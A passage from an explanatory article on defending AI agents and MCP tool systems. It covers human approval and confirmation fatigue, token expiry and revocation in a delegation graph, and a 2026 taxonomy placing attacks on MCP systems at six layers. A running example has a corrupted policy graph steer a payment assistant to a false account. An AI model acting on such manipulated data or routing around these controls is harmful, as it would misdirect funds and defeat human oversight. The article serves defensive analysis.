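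The people and programs that can write to the policy graph need tighter control than the agents it governs, and an agent's own credentials should never allow it to change that graph.

### Approval, expiry and revocation

Human approval can catch what fixed rules miss, but Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which users click through requests without reading them. If an audit flagged a quarter of legitimate tasks, Ana would soon start doing this. She would be more likely to read a request that appeared only before the first payment to a new account. But if that request shows only the supplier's name and Account 2, both taken from the corrupted graph, she has no reason to refuse it.

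Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. In the Salesloft Drift theft, the attackers used stolen tokens for at least ten days. Tokens that expired after an hour would have forced them to keep stealing new ones. Expiry does little to prevent a payment to a false account number, because the assistant needs only seconds to send the money.

Revocation lets a company withdraw access before the expiry time. Ibrahim and Li point out that the contents of an ordinary access token stay fixed after a service issues it. Their system checks the current graph on every request, so deleting a delegation takes effect on the next request. Deleting one link may not be enough, though, because the agent keeps its access if another valid chain remains.

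### Where the defences sit

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on MCP systems by the layer that can stop them. The six layers are the model provider, the host application, the client software, the server and its tools, the network, and the registries and supply chain through which tools reach users. The paper assigns each attack a primary layer, the earliest one that can prevent it, and a secondary layer to contain it if the primary layer fails.

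Rostamzadeh and colleagues mapped published defences onto these layers and found that most protect tools, with persistent gaps at the host, the network and the supply chain. Defences are therefore weak against agents with more tools than they need, a host problem, and against swapped or altered tool versions, a supply-chain problem. The gap at the host is the most striking, because they describe the host as the last programmable point of control before a tool runs. FIDES's label checks and Shavit's audit would both fit there.

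The mapping covers which defences exist, but not how well they work. None of the six layers is the database behind a tool, so a company could assign every layer to a team and still have nobody responsible for the accuracy of Supplier A's account number.
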